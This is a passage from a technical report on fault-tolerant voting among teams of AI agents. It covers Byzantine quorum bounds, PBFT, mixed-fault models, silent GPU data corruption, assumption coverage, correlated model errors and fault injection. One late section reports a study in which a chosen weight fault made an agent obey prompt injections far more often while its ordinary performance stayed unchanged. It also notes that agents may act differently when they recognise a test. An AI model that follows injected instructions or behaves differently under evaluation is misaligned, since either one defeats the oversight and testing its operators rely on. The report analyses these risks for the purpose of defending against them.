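Protocols for benign failures assume that every message that arrives is true. A Byzantine agent can send wrong content or equivocate while appearing healthy. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describes a replica that confirms a change and then discards it. A single vote is therefore weaker evidence than it is under benign failures, so a decision needs more votes.

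### Why lies require larger quorums

A quorum is a set of components large enough for its vote to decide the outcome. If seven agents can fail only by crashing, and delays have no known bound, a quorum is four agents, because any two groups of four share at least one member.

Overlapping quorums don't guarantee a correct read if the only replica they share is Byzantine. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2018) give an example with three replicas, one of them Byzantine. A client sets X to 1 and gets an "OK" from two replicas, including the Byzantine one. A second client then reads X from the Byzantine replica and from the replica that missed the update, and both return 0.

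A team of six agents with two Byzantine members can also reach conflicting decisions. Agents 1 and 2 vote "approve" and Agents 3 and 4 vote "reject". Agents 5 and 6, the Byzantine members, send "approve" to the first pair and "reject" to the second. If messages between the two pairs are slow, Agents 1 and 2 see four votes to approve. They can't wait for more, because the two agents they haven't heard from may be the faulty ones, so they approve. Agents 3 and 4 reject for the same reason.

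Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, give the general argument for how many replicas, *n*, are needed to tolerate *f* faulty ones. The system must be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f* replicas, since *f* may never answer. But the replicas that haven't answered may only be slow, in which case *f* of those that did answer may be faulty. The correct answers must still outnumber the incorrect ones, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

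With *n* = 3*f* + 1, a quorum has 2*f* + 1 members. Two quorums have 4*f* + 2 members in total, but there are only 3*f* + 1 components, so at least *f* + 1 components belong to both. At most *f* of these are Byzantine, so at least one is correct, and a correct component does not vote for two conflicting values. With seven agents and *f* = 2, a quorum is five agents, and any two quorums share at least three. With crashes alone, *n* = 2*f* + 1 was enough because the quorums only had to share one truthful agent.

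The team can also choose a quorum other than five. According to slides from Stanford University, a system of *n* nodes with quorums of size *T* stays safe with up to 2*T* − *n* − 1 Byzantine nodes and stays live with up to *n* − *T* failed ones. With a quorum of six, the seven agents would never make conflicting decisions even if four of them lied, but two silent agents could block the vote. With a quorum of four, the vote could still finish with three agents silent, but one lying agent could cause conflicting decisions. An engineer who fears a wrong approval much more than a delay can raise the quorum to get extra protection without adding an agent.

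Adding only one or two agents to the team of seven, however, would increase traffic without raising *f*, so the next useful size is ten. Castro and Liskov use exactly 3*f* + 1 replicas for the same reason.

### A protocol that does not trust its leader

Liskov's group built a replication protocol that tolerates crashes, Viewstamped Replication, in the 1980s and extended it to Byzantine failures a decade later as PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance). In both, one replica acts as primary and orders the requests. In the crash protocol, the other replicas accept that order. A Byzantine primary, however, could send some replicas a message that request 25 is "approve" and others a message that it is "reject", and each message would look valid on its own.

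PBFT therefore adds a phase, on the principle that, in Liskov's words, "we can trust the group but not the individuals". The primary sends its signed proposal to the backups. Each backup that accepts it sends all the other replicas a statement of what it received. Once a replica has the proposal and 2*f* matching statements from backups, no conflicting proposal can gather as much support under the same primary, so the replica sends everyone a commit message. It carries out the request after collecting 2*f* + 1 matching commits.

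Seven replicas exchange 12 messages per request under the crash protocol, six from the primary and six replies. Under PBFT they exchange 84, made up of six proposals, 36 prepare messages from the backups and 42 commits. PBFT's message count grows with the square of the number of replicas instead of linearly.

Replacing a faulty primary is harder still. Suppose the old primary gave two requests the same number, and one of them went through. The changeover might include only one correct replica that saw this happen. Up to 2*f* others may support the wrong request: *f* faulty replicas and *f* correct ones that the old primary deceived. With seven agents (*f* = 2), that is four against one, so a majority vote would choose the wrong request. PBFT instead relies on certificates, which are collections of matching signed messages from 2*f* + 1 replicas. Any replica can check a certificate for itself,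 so a certificate from one correct replica is enough to override the other four.

The extra traffic can still have little effect on speed in practice. Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system on PBFT, and it ran 3 percent slower than a standard one without replication. They also designed PBFT so that its safety didn't depend on message delays. If it did, an attacker could delay correct replicas until the others excluded them as faulty, and delaying a replica is usually easier than taking control of it.

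### What signatures change, and the limits for seven agents

With signatures, an agent can't misreport what a peer said, and two conflicting signed votes prove that their sender equivocated. In a synchronous system, this raises the limit from *f* < *n*/3 to *f* < *n*/2, as Loss, Shi and Stern recall in *Optimal Consensus in the Presence of Overlapping Faults and Total Omission*. Under partial synchrony, the limit stays at *f* < *n*/3. In the six-agent example, even if Agents 5 and 6 signed all their votes, the two pairs would discover the contradiction only after both pairs had decided.

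The table shows how many of the seven agents may fail, with the general bound in brackets.

| Failures | Signatures | Delay bound known | Delay bound holds only eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | not needed | 6 (*f* < *n*) | 3 (*f* < *n*/2) |
| Omission of either kind, uniform agreement | not needed | 3 (*f* < *n*/2) | 3 (*f* < *n*/2) |
| Byzantine | no | 2 (*f* < *n*/3) | 2 (*f* < *n*/3) |
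| Byzantine | yes | 3 (*f* < *n*/2) | 2 (*f* < *n*/3) |

If the designer doesn't trust any time limit, planning for Byzantine failures instead of crashes reduces the number of faulty agents the system can tolerate from three to two. If there is a trustworthy time limit, the number falls from six to three or two.

Decentralized Thoughts mentions an apparent exception, a signed protocol by Dolev and Strong that tolerates any *f* below *n* if nobody has to prove the outcome to an outsider. It solves broadcast, in which one agent announces a value and the correct agents only have to end up with the same one. It can't protect a vote in which every agent starts with its own verdict. If three correct agents vote "approve" and four Byzantine agents behave exactly like honest agents that voted "reject", nothing in the messages shows which group is faulty.

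### Voting on outputs

Sometimes the replicas don't have to agree among themselves, because someone else compares their answers. Schneider shows that 2*f* + 1 replicas are then enough to tolerate *f* failures, even Byzantine ones. With seven replicas and *f* = 3, the four correct answers outvote the three wrong ones. If failures are fail-stop, *f* + 1 replicas are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

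The smaller number is enough only if the voter works. A single voter could itself fail, so Schneider places the voting in whatever uses the result. An aircraft's wing flap can have 2*f* + 1 actuators and move in the direction that most of them push. For the seven agents, the voter would be the program that installs the change. If that program is broken, the installation goes wrong wherever the voting takes place.

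Correct replicas must also give the same answer. Schneider requires them to be deterministic, start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order. Delivering the same requests to every replica is also an agreement problem, so 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough only for the last step, comparing the answers. PBFT uses 3*f* + 1 replicas to agree on the order of requests, and the client accepts a result once *f* + 1 replies match.

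Correct AI agents that each judge a change for themselves may not all vote the same way. Suppose four correct agents split three to one in favour of approval, and three Byzantine agents vote "reject". The change fails by four votes to three, although most of the correct agents wanted it. A majority vote can withstand *f* Byzantine agents only if the correct agents favour one side by more than *f* votes.

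Numbers are easier to protect. Schneider suggests taking the median of 2*f* + 1 sensor readings. If at most *f* of them are faulty, the median is either a correct reading or lies between two correct readings. For example, if four correct agents estimate that the change will cause 4, 5, 5 and 6 minutes of downtime and three faulty ones say 500, the median is 6, while the average is just over 217.

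### Mixed failures

Treating every faulty agent as Byzantine is wasteful if most failures are milder. In *A continuum of failure models for distributed computing*, Garay and Perry (1992) started from the experience that the overwhelming majority of failures are crashes. Their model sets a maximum number of faulty processors and a smaller maximum for how many of those may be Byzantine.

Later models also set separate limits on omission failures. Let *t* be the number of Byzantine agents, *s* the number with send omissions and *r* the number with receive omissions. In 2009, Hauser, Maurer and Zikas showed that agreement is possible in a synchronous system without cryptography if *n* > 3*t* + *s* + *r*. With signatures, *n* > 2*t* + *s* + *r* is enough. *Zombies and Ghosts* (Loss and Stern, 2023) gave the first protocol to reach this bound for general send omissions. An earlier protocol worked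 only if a faulty agent lost either all or none of its messages in a round.

The signed bound follows from counting votes. Suppose a correct agent proposes "approve" and the others vote on the proposal. The *t* Byzantine agents may not vote, *s* votes may get lost when they are sent, and *r* agents may never receive the proposal. A correct agent counting the votes can therefore rely on getting only *n* − *t* − *s* − *r* of them. These must outnumber the *t* votes that Byzantine agents could produce on their own, so the bound is *n* − *t* − *s* − *r* > *t*.

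Suppose one agent is Byzantine, two have send omissions and one has receive omissions. With signatures, *n* must exceed 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so six agents are enough. If the designer counts all four faulty agents as Byzantine, *n* must exceed 8, so nine agents are needed. Without signatures, the mixture requires *n* to exceed 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the team of seven can still handle it. That team couldn't handle four Byzantine agents even with signatures.

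This saving depends on knowing which direction will fail. Loss, Shi and Stern extended the signed result to agents that lose messages both ways, each of which counts twice, once in *s* and once in *r*. If all three agents with bad connections lose messages both ways, *n* must exceed 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and the team needs nine agents again. A designer who can't predict whether a bad connection will lose incoming or outgoing messages, and therefore sets both *s* and *r* to three, also needs nine. With signatures, a two-way omission failure therefore takes as many agents to tolerate as a Byzantine one, which is consistent with the two entries of 3 in the table.

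For the same nine agents, the mixed model still gives uniform agreement among all agents that aren't Byzantine, which matters if an agent with a bad connection can install the change by itself.

Loss and colleagues also studied teams in which no agent is Byzantine but every agent has a bad connection. In a team of seven, their protocol tolerates three agents losing outgoing messages and the other four losing incoming ones, and all agents that produce a decision still produce the same one. No protocol can do this if even one of the three also loses incoming messages.

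Their survey of earlier work covers two other relevant mixtures. Under partial synchrony, the UpRight system tolerates *t* Byzantine and *k* benign failures if *n* > 3*t* + 2*k*. Tolerating one Byzantine agent and three benign failures would then take ten agents, compared with 13 if all four count as Byzantine. The other mixture includes components that may send wrong content but must send the same content to every peer. In the protocols of Thambidurai and Park and of Lincoln and Rushby, each of these components adds two to the bound, while a fully Byzantine component adds three and a benign failure adds one. So even without signatures, seven agents can tolerate three that send the same wrong content to everyone, but only two that may equivocate.

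### The price of a mixed-fault protocol

The first protocols to reach the signed bound used a lot of communication. Loss and Stern's takes 27 rounds on average, and its traffic grows as *n*⁵. The version for two-way omissions takes 31 rounds, and its traffic grows at the same rate. *OmniBA* (Kamp, Loss and colleagues, 2026) reduced the growth to *n*². Its protocol takes at most 18.1 expected rounds if fewer than half of the agents are faulty, and at most 32.2 if fewer than three quarters are. For any fixed share of working agents, the expected number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the team. Feng and colleagues independently reached *n*², with 40 rounds, or 44 if omissions may go both ways.

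The older protocols sent every message through an extra layer in which peers relayed and confirmed it, so that an agent could detect that its own connection was failing and fall silent. OmniBA gets most of this information by counting the messages that arrive anyway. In the six-agent example, an agent needs two matching votes if it has received three or four messages, three if it has received five, and four if it has received all six. Each message beyond the fourth must have come from an agent that could have been silent, so the threshold rises to ensure that at least one vote comes from an agent that is neither Byzantine nor losing its outgoing messages. Before committing, an agent also checks that its result has reached at least one agent that can pass it on.

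OmniBA requires a synchronous system whose agents have threshold signatures (which combine signatures from several agents into one) and can securely erase old signing keys. It also assumes that each omission-faulty agent may lose messages in only one direction, and that an attacker may take over agents during the run but can't call back a message that its victim has already sent. Feng and colleagues don't need these two assumptions.

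The better growth rate hardly matters for a team of six or seven. At 25 seconds per round, 27 to 32 rounds take 11 to 13 minutes. Kamp and colleagues report that OmniBA can finish within nine rounds, or under four minutes, if the set of faulty agents is fixed in advance and the first leader works. Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 signed protocol takes *f* + 1 rounds, so nine agents that treat all four failures as Byzantine would finish in five rounds, or about two minutes. An engineer who needs a fast result might prefer to run the three extra agents.

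### Byzantine failures without an attacker

These bounds apply whether or not the fault is malicious. Castro and Liskov named software errors alongside attacks as causes of Byzantine behaviour, and hardware can cause it too. In silent data corruption, for example, a processor computes a wrong result with no sign of an error.

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that a few processor cores per several thousand machines at Google occasionally miscalculated. According to the paper, most system software assumes that processors are fail-stop. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) traced missing data at Facebook, now Meta, to a calculation of file sizes. Before decompressing a file, the software checked that its size was above zero. A faulty processor sometimes returned zero for files that had content, so the software skipped them, and the fault first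 showed up as a report of lost data downstream.

AI training has made the problem more visible because it occupies thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for this fault. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, where a detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure.

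That is one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job with 10,000 GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures from other companies. Google sees an incident every one to two weeks in its training clusters. At Meta, a run on 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, and about 1.4 percent of these were silent corruption, or about one every eight days.

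At the same rate, seven agents running on eight GPUs each would have an incident about once in four years. But this average is misleading for a small team, because the errors come from a few defective GPUs that fail repeatedly. A team may see many errors or none, depending on whether it has one of these GPUs. Among the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, some gave a wrong result every time they ran the triggering workload, and others did so only once in 100 million runs.

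The errors also vary in form. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct result was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, and the wrong ones were a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, and infinity. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a wrong value crashed the program at a later step whose code was correct. From outside, this appeared to be a crash failure, and engineers looked for a software bug.

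If such an error flips Agent 4's verdict before the agent signs it, all six peers receive the same wrong vote with a valid signature. Checking the signature can't reveal the error, because it only proves who sent the vote. If the error instead occurs while Agent 4 is preparing the copy for Agent 6, Agent 6 receives a different vote from the other peers, so Agent 4 has accidentally equivocated. Neither case fits a benign fault class, although the first needs only the two-unit allowance for agents that send the same wrong value to everyone.

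Testing the hardware in advance doesn't justify ruling these failures out. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, and the processors' own error counters and temperature readings showed nothing unusual. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40 percent appeared after about a year of use.

Doing the same calculation twice and comparing the results does work. Two copies are enough to detect an error but not to tell which copy is wrong, so Zheng and colleagues compare a suspicious group of GPUs with a healthy reference group. For this comparison, healthy GPUs must produce results that match to the last bit. The engineers achieved this by fixing the order of every calculation, which slowed training by less than 0.01 percent.

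Finding the faulty component also lets operators remove it. Schneider points out that a voting system can survive more than *f* failures over its lifetime if it removes faulty replicas quickly enough. If three of seven replicas are faulty, the system can't withstand a fourth failure, but it can if the operator first removes two of the faulty ones, leaving five replicas. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found 13 incidents in the first half of their deployment and five in the second, as operators took the defective GPUs out of service.

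## Choosing between models by assumption coverage

In Meta's training run, about 1.4 percent of the hardware failures were silent corruption, so an engineer who had assumed that failed processors always stop would have been wrong about those failures. Assuming Byzantine failures would have covered them, but it requires more processors, each of which can also fail. David Powell's *Failure Mode Assumptions and Assumption Coverage* (1992) shows how to weigh the risk of a wrong assumption against the risk added by the extra processors.

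### Assumptions as a ceiling on dependability

A proof that a protocol works applies only while the protocol's assumptions hold. If X stands for all these assumptions together, Powell writes the chance that the real system works as

Pr(works) = Pr(works | X) × Pr(X) + ε

The first factor is the chance that the system works when the assumptions hold, which is 1 for a proven and correctly built protocol. Pr(X) is the chance that the assumptions hold. The last term, ε, is the chance that the assumptions fail but the system works anyway. For example, Agent 7 might lie about a vote that wasn't close, so the lie doesn't change the result. A designer can't count on such luck, so the reliability they can claim is at most Pr(X).

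A more permissive fault model allows more kinds of failure, so its assumption about how components fail is true at least as often as a stricter model's. Powell measures this with assumption coverage. *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, by Freiling and Armknecht, summarises his definition for a single component as the probability *p* that the component behaves as assumed, given that it has failed. If 99 of 100 failures are crashes, the crash model has *p* = 0.99. The Byzantine model always has *p* = 1 because it allows any behaviour.

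But the assumption X also includes a limit on how many components fail, and a system built on the permissive model is more likely to exceed that limit because it needs more units. With a known delay bound, tolerating one crash takes two units, while tolerating one Byzantine failure takes four. Four units have twice as many chances to fail, and a second failure exceeds the limit. Powell therefore concludes that permissive models have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability".

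Timing assumptions also have a coverage. If every message must arrive on time, the chance that the assumption holds shrinks with each message sent. Seven agents that each message all the others in three rounds send 126 messages to reach one decision. If one message in a million is late or lost, the assumption fails in about one decision in 8,000, which may matter more than anything the agents themselves do.

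### The break-even for a ten-hour mission

In Powell's example, a unit fails on average once in five years, or 43,800 hours, and the system has to run for ten hours without repairs. The chance that a given unit fails during the mission is

*q* = 1 − e^(−10/43,800) ≈ 0.00023

Powell plotted his results from a model of the system's successive states. The figures below come from this report's own, simpler calculation. It uses the same inputs and assumes that units fail independently and that any failure outside the fault model brings the system down.

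A four-unit system that tolerates one arbitrary failure is lost if two or more units fail. There are six possible pairs, so the probability is about 6*q*², or 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. A two-unit system that tolerates one crash is lost if exactly one unit fails other than by crashing, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), or if both units fail, which has probability *q*². Since *q* is tiny, the total is close to 2*q*(1 − *p*) + *q*².

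| Design | Coverage *p* | System failures per 10 million missions |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | – | 2,283 |
| Four units, one arbitrary failure | 1 | 3.1 |
| Two units, one crash | 0.98 | 92 |
| Two units, one crash | 0.99 | 46 |
| Two units, one crash | 0.999 | 5.1 |
| Two units, one crash | 0.9999 | 1.0 |
| Two units, one crash | 1 | 0.5 |

The two designs are equally reliable when 2*q*(1 − *p*) + *q*² = 6*q*², which gives 1 − *p* = 2.5*q*, or *p* ≈ 0.9994. If *p* is higher, the two-unit design is both cheaper and more reliable. If *p* is lower, the engineer has to decide whether the other design's extra reliability is worth two more units. The second unit stops being useful when *p* falls to one half, because the pair then fails as often as a single unit.

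Adding units to tolerate more crashes doesn't make up for poor coverage. In a three-unit system that tolerates two crashes, the main risk becomes 3*q*(1 − *p*), since any of the three units may fail in a way the design doesn't allow. At *p* = 0.9994, this system fails more often than the two-unit one. The third unit helps only if *p* is above about 0.9998.

Measured coverage can easily fall short of these values. Kopetz reported ratios between silent and non-silent failures that correspond to a *p* of about 0.98 without an error detector and 0.999 with a local guardian. These ratios are order-of-magnitude estimates and cover only timing failures, but both values of *p* are below the break-even.

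The break-even also depends on the length of the mission, because *q* does. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) puts the annual failure rate of servers at 4 percent and the rate of corrupted computation at Google at about 0.01 percent. If both are yearly rates and all other failures are crashes, *p* is about 0.9975. Over ten hours, two servers would then be about 18 times as likely to fail as four. Over a year without repairs, the probability of failure would be 0.18 percent for two servers and 0.91 percent for four. Wrong results are the main danger on a short mission, but on a long one the system is more likely to run out of working servers.

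Frank and colleagues object to designing for a fixed *f*, since more than *f* components can always fail. They calculated that if each node has a 1 percent chance of failing, four nodes running PBFT stay safe and live with a probability of 99.94 percent. Three nodes running Raft reach 99.97 percent if every failure is a crash. Their figures also show that adding an eighth member to a team of seven can improve safety even though, as noted earlier, it doesn't raise *f*. With eight nodes and a quorum of six, the chance of an unsafe outcome falls from 0.003 percent to 0.00007 percent, because conflicting decisions require four Byzantine nodes instead of three. The chance that the system gets stuck rises only from 0.003 to 0.005 percent.

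### An agent that fails on one task in twenty

An AI agent may fail far more often than a flight computer. Take an invented agent that fails on 5 percent of its tasks, and assume again that agents fail independently. Four agents that tolerate one arbitrary failure are lost with probability

6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percent. Two agents that tolerate one crash are lost with probability 0.095(1 − *p*) + 0.0025. The two are equal at *p* ≈ 0.88.

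So the crash assumption can be wrong for about one failure in eight before the four-agent design becomes the better one. Using four agents gives less protection when each agent fails often, because two of the four are then more likely to fail. A group of four of these agents fails only about 3.6 times less often than one agent, while a group of four of Powell's units fails about 730 times less often than one unit.

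The team of seven already has its agents, so its comparison is different. With no trusted time limit, it can tolerate either three crashes or two failures of any kind, depending on the protocol. The Byzantine protocol fails if three or more agents fail, which happens on 0.38 percent of tasks. The crash protocol fails if four or more agents crash, which happens on only 0.02 percent of tasks, or if any of the seven fails without crashing, which adds about 0.35(1 − *p*) to the probability of failure. The two protocols are now equally reliable at close to *p* = 0.99. The crash protocol still saves messages but no longer saves agents, and it exposes the decision to a wrong answer from any of seven agents instead of two.

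These calculations count every wrong verdict as a violation of the crash model, so *p* is the share of failures in which the agent stops responding. An agent that mostly fails by answering wrongly has a low *p*, whatever its overall error rate.

### When the agents fail together

All these results assume that agents fail independently. Suppose each agent still fails on 5 percent of tasks, but on 1 percent of tasks all agents fail together, for example because they share a model that can't handle the input. On the remaining tasks, each agent fails independently with probability of about 4 percent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) models failures the same way. If a shared failure has probability π and each of *m* models otherwise fails independently with probability α, they all fail at once with probability π + (1 − π)α^*m*. As *m* grows, this probability approaches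 π.

| Agents | Arbitrary failures tolerated | System failures, all independent | System failures, 1% of tasks shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.40% | 1.92% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 1.20% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10% | 1.05% |

With four agents, the shared cause accounts for more than half of the system's failures, and with ten it accounts for nearly all of them. Going from four agents to ten cuts failures by a factor of 14 if the agents fail independently, but by a factor of less than two if they share a cause of failure. The shared cause hardly affects the choice between the crash and Byzantine designs, because it makes both fail. The break-even for two agents against four moves only from 0.88 to 0.90.

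An even smaller proportion of shared failures would make the flight computer much less reliable. If 1 percent of each unit's failures also affected the other three, the four-unit system would fail in at least 23 of 10 million missions instead of 3.

An assumed 1 percent is not extravagant for language models. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.19 between the failures of any two agents. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. They give the rate of joint error as

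*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates (not coverages) and ρ is the correlation. For two agents that each fail 5 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.25 raises joint failures from 0.25 percent to 1.4 percent. Choosing models from different families helped less than one might hope. In one test that read the models' internal states, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still both accepted 8.9 percent of the false claims, compared with 9.8 percent within a family. Copies of one model should do no better, given that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

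Pairwise correlations aren't enough to predict how often a whole team of models will fail together. Chen proves that groups of three or more models can have the same pairwise correlations but different rates of total failure. In Chen's test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent.

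A vote can also fail when some of its members are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

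### Measuring coverage by fault injection

Engineers tend to guess coverage badly. Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, complains that designers dismiss failure modes as "not credible" even though they occur far more often than the requirements allow. Waiting for natural failures is rarely practical, so experimenters inject faults and count the escapes, which are the faults that produce behaviour outside the model.

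Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, tested a prototype of Delta-4, a European design for factory and business computers. Each of its four nodes had a host computer, which could fail in any way, and a network controller, which was supposed to fall silent when it failed. Everything else depended on the controllers failing silently, so the researchers injected faults into one node's controller. On 86 chips, they forced up to three pins at a time to zero or one while the nodes exchanged different kinds of traffic. Then they checked whether the other three nodes still received the same messages in the same order and agreed on which nodes were present. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each.

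The first version passed this check after 85 percent of the faults that took effect, and a software revision raised the figure to 90 percent. A new controller with duplicated, self-checking hardware reached 99.55 percent (95 percent confidence interval 99.34 to 99.70), with 18 escapes in 4,019 trials. The fault made one healthy node drop out in about 13 of the escapes and took down all three in the other five.

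That coverage is good, but it would not be high enough to justify choosing two units for Powell's ten-hour mission. At *p* = 0.9955, the pair would fail in about 21 of 10 million missions, seven times as often as the four-unit design. Small uncertainties in coverage also produce large uncertainties in the result. Under their more favourable assumptions, Arlat and colleagues estimated that the four-node system would last about 2,000 times as long as a single node before failing, but the confidence limits on coverage gave a range of 800 to 4,000.

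Trials in which the fault has no effect provide no information about coverage. In a typical Delta-4 series, 7 percent of the injected faults never caused an error, and Arlat and colleagues left them out. Tests of AI agents need a stricter version of this rule. *SSCBench* (2026) examines claims that an agent relied on a false fact despite evidence against it. Such a claim is valid only if the agent could see the evidence before it first used the fact, and the agent itself chooses whether to look.

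The injected faults should also resemble those expected in service, and Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling both the faults and the system's activity from their expected distribution. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed messages between language-model agents and checked whether the resulting task failures gave any immediate sign. Of 8,335 failures, 20.7 percent gave none. If these silent failures count as escapes, *p* is about 0.79, below the break-even of 0.88 for two agents against four.

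But that average depends on which faults the experimenters chose. When part of a message was missing, 76.2 percent of failures were silent, and when the final evidence never arrived, none were. If an engineer expects only these two faults, the two-agent design is better as long as partial messages cause fewer than about one failure in six. Both are faults in communication rather than in the agents, so the figures are only an analogue of *p*, but any measured coverage depends on the mix of faults in the same way.

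Counting escapes also requires knowing the right answer. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two random bits in a model's weights and ran it as an agent. Some faults made it repeat one token until it hit its output limit, which is easy to notice. Others left it fluent, but it produced correctly formatted actions that were wrong, such as an unjustified update to a transaction.

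An experimenter without an answer key can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, one of which had to be false, so two models that both accepted both claims had made a shared error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the case. A coverage estimate based on such a check would be too high, because the check can't distinguish the remaining shared errors from agreement on the truth.

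### How many trials are enough

Suppose *N* random trials produce no escape. If the true coverage were *p*, this would happen with probability *p*^*N*. For 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least *p*, the experimenter needs *p*^*N* ≤ 0.05, so

*N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p* ≈ 3 / (1 − *p*)

| Comparison | Break-even *p* | Trials needed with no escape |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents or four, each failing on 5% of tasks | 0.88 | 24 |
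| Crash or Byzantine protocol for seven such agents | 0.99 | about 300 |
| Two flight units or four, ten-hour mission | 0.9994 | about 5,250 |

A single escape raises the 24-trial requirement to 38 trials and the 5,250-trial requirement to about 8,300. Chen applies a similar bound to shared failures. In a test of 52 models on 130 science questions, no question was missed by every model. This result supports an upper limit of about 3 percent on the rate at which all the models fail on the same question, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

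Only failures count as trials, because *p* describes what happens once a component has failed. An agent that fails on 5 percent of tasks needs about 480 tasks to produce 24 failures without fault injection. Powell's units would take about 26,000 unit-years to fail 5,250 times. Injecting the same number of faults at five minutes each, as on Delta-4, takes 18 days.

No such shortcut exists for independence. To show directly that the four-unit system fails in no more than 3.1 of 10 million missions, an experimenter would have to observe about 9.6 million ten-hour missions without a failure, or roughly 11,000 years of operation. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the units' individual failure rates, assuming the units fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify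 this assumption for separately written programs at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

### Random trials and chosen cases

Random trials estimate how often escapes occur among cases like those sampled, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose one input in a million makes Agent 6 follow an outsider's instructions. A series of 5,250 random trials would have a 99.5 percent chance of missing that input, and the experimenter would then report a coverage of at least 0.9994. An attacker who finds the input can use it on every task, causing failures at will that aren't crashes.

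Rubey and colleagues found a gap of this kind with random hardware faults. They measured how often their agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in its input data, an attack called prompt injection. Averaged over many random faults, the attack success rate barely changed, from 32.7 to 32.5 percent. They then picked one fault that had caused an attack to succeed and tested the damaged model on the whole benchmark. The success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent overall, and from 57 to 92 percent in a group of tasks set in a workplace chat system. The model's performance on ordinary tasks did not drop, so a routine check of its usefulness would not have revealed the damage.

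Coverage can also change in response to the defence. Freiling and Armknecht, reporting on a discussion between specialists in fault tolerance and cryptography, note that the mechanism for tolerating random faults doesn't affect how often they occur. For example, error correction doesn't change how often a memory chip flips bits. An attacker, however, may give up against a strong defence or go around a weak one. In security, an expert therefore usually sets the assumption about the attacker and has to keep checking whether it still holds. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same difficulty, even with no outside attacker.

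Deliberate failures therefore have no fixed *p* that an engineer could measure and compare with a break-even. The Byzantine model still has a coverage of 1, because it allows anything an attacker does with a captured agent. But its limit on the number of captured agents is still an assumption, and an attacker who finds an input that captures one agent can try it on all seven.

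## Jammed agents and lost or delayed messages

A radio jammer is an attacker that can stop or delay messages but can't forge a vote or make an agent lie. The agents can still trust whatever arrives, but the jammer influences which messages arrive. Suppose the seven agents now fly on seven drones and vote by radio on a change of route.

### What a jammer does to each drone

Jamming works at the receiving antenna, where noise overwhelms the signal. A drone close to the jammer may therefore receive nothing while distant peers still receive its transmissions.

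| Situation | What happens to the messages | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 4 flies close to the jammer | It hears nobody, but distant peers hear it | receive omission |
| The jammer transmits whenever Agent 3 does | Agent 3 hears everyone, but nobody hears it | send omission |
| Noise covers both Agent 6 and its peers | Agent 6 neither hears nor reaches anyone | both kinds of omission |
| Agent 5's radio waits for a quiet channel before sending | Its verdict arrives late | timing failure, or send omission if peers discard late votes |
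| A radio weapon disables Agent 2's electronics | Agent 2 falls silent for good | crash |

The last row is a different kind of attack. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports on a weapon that hit several drones at once with almost immediate effect. It causes crash failures that share a cause, whereas a jammed drone keeps working and may rejoin the team a minute later.

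### Faults that belong to no agent

Under the omission model, Agent 3 in the second row is faulty for the whole run, even though its transmitter works perfectly. Santoro and Widmayer (2007), in *Agreement in synchronous networks with ubiquitous faults*, object that if any processor may occasionally lose a message, the whole system will soon count as unusable under a model that attributes losses to faulty processors.

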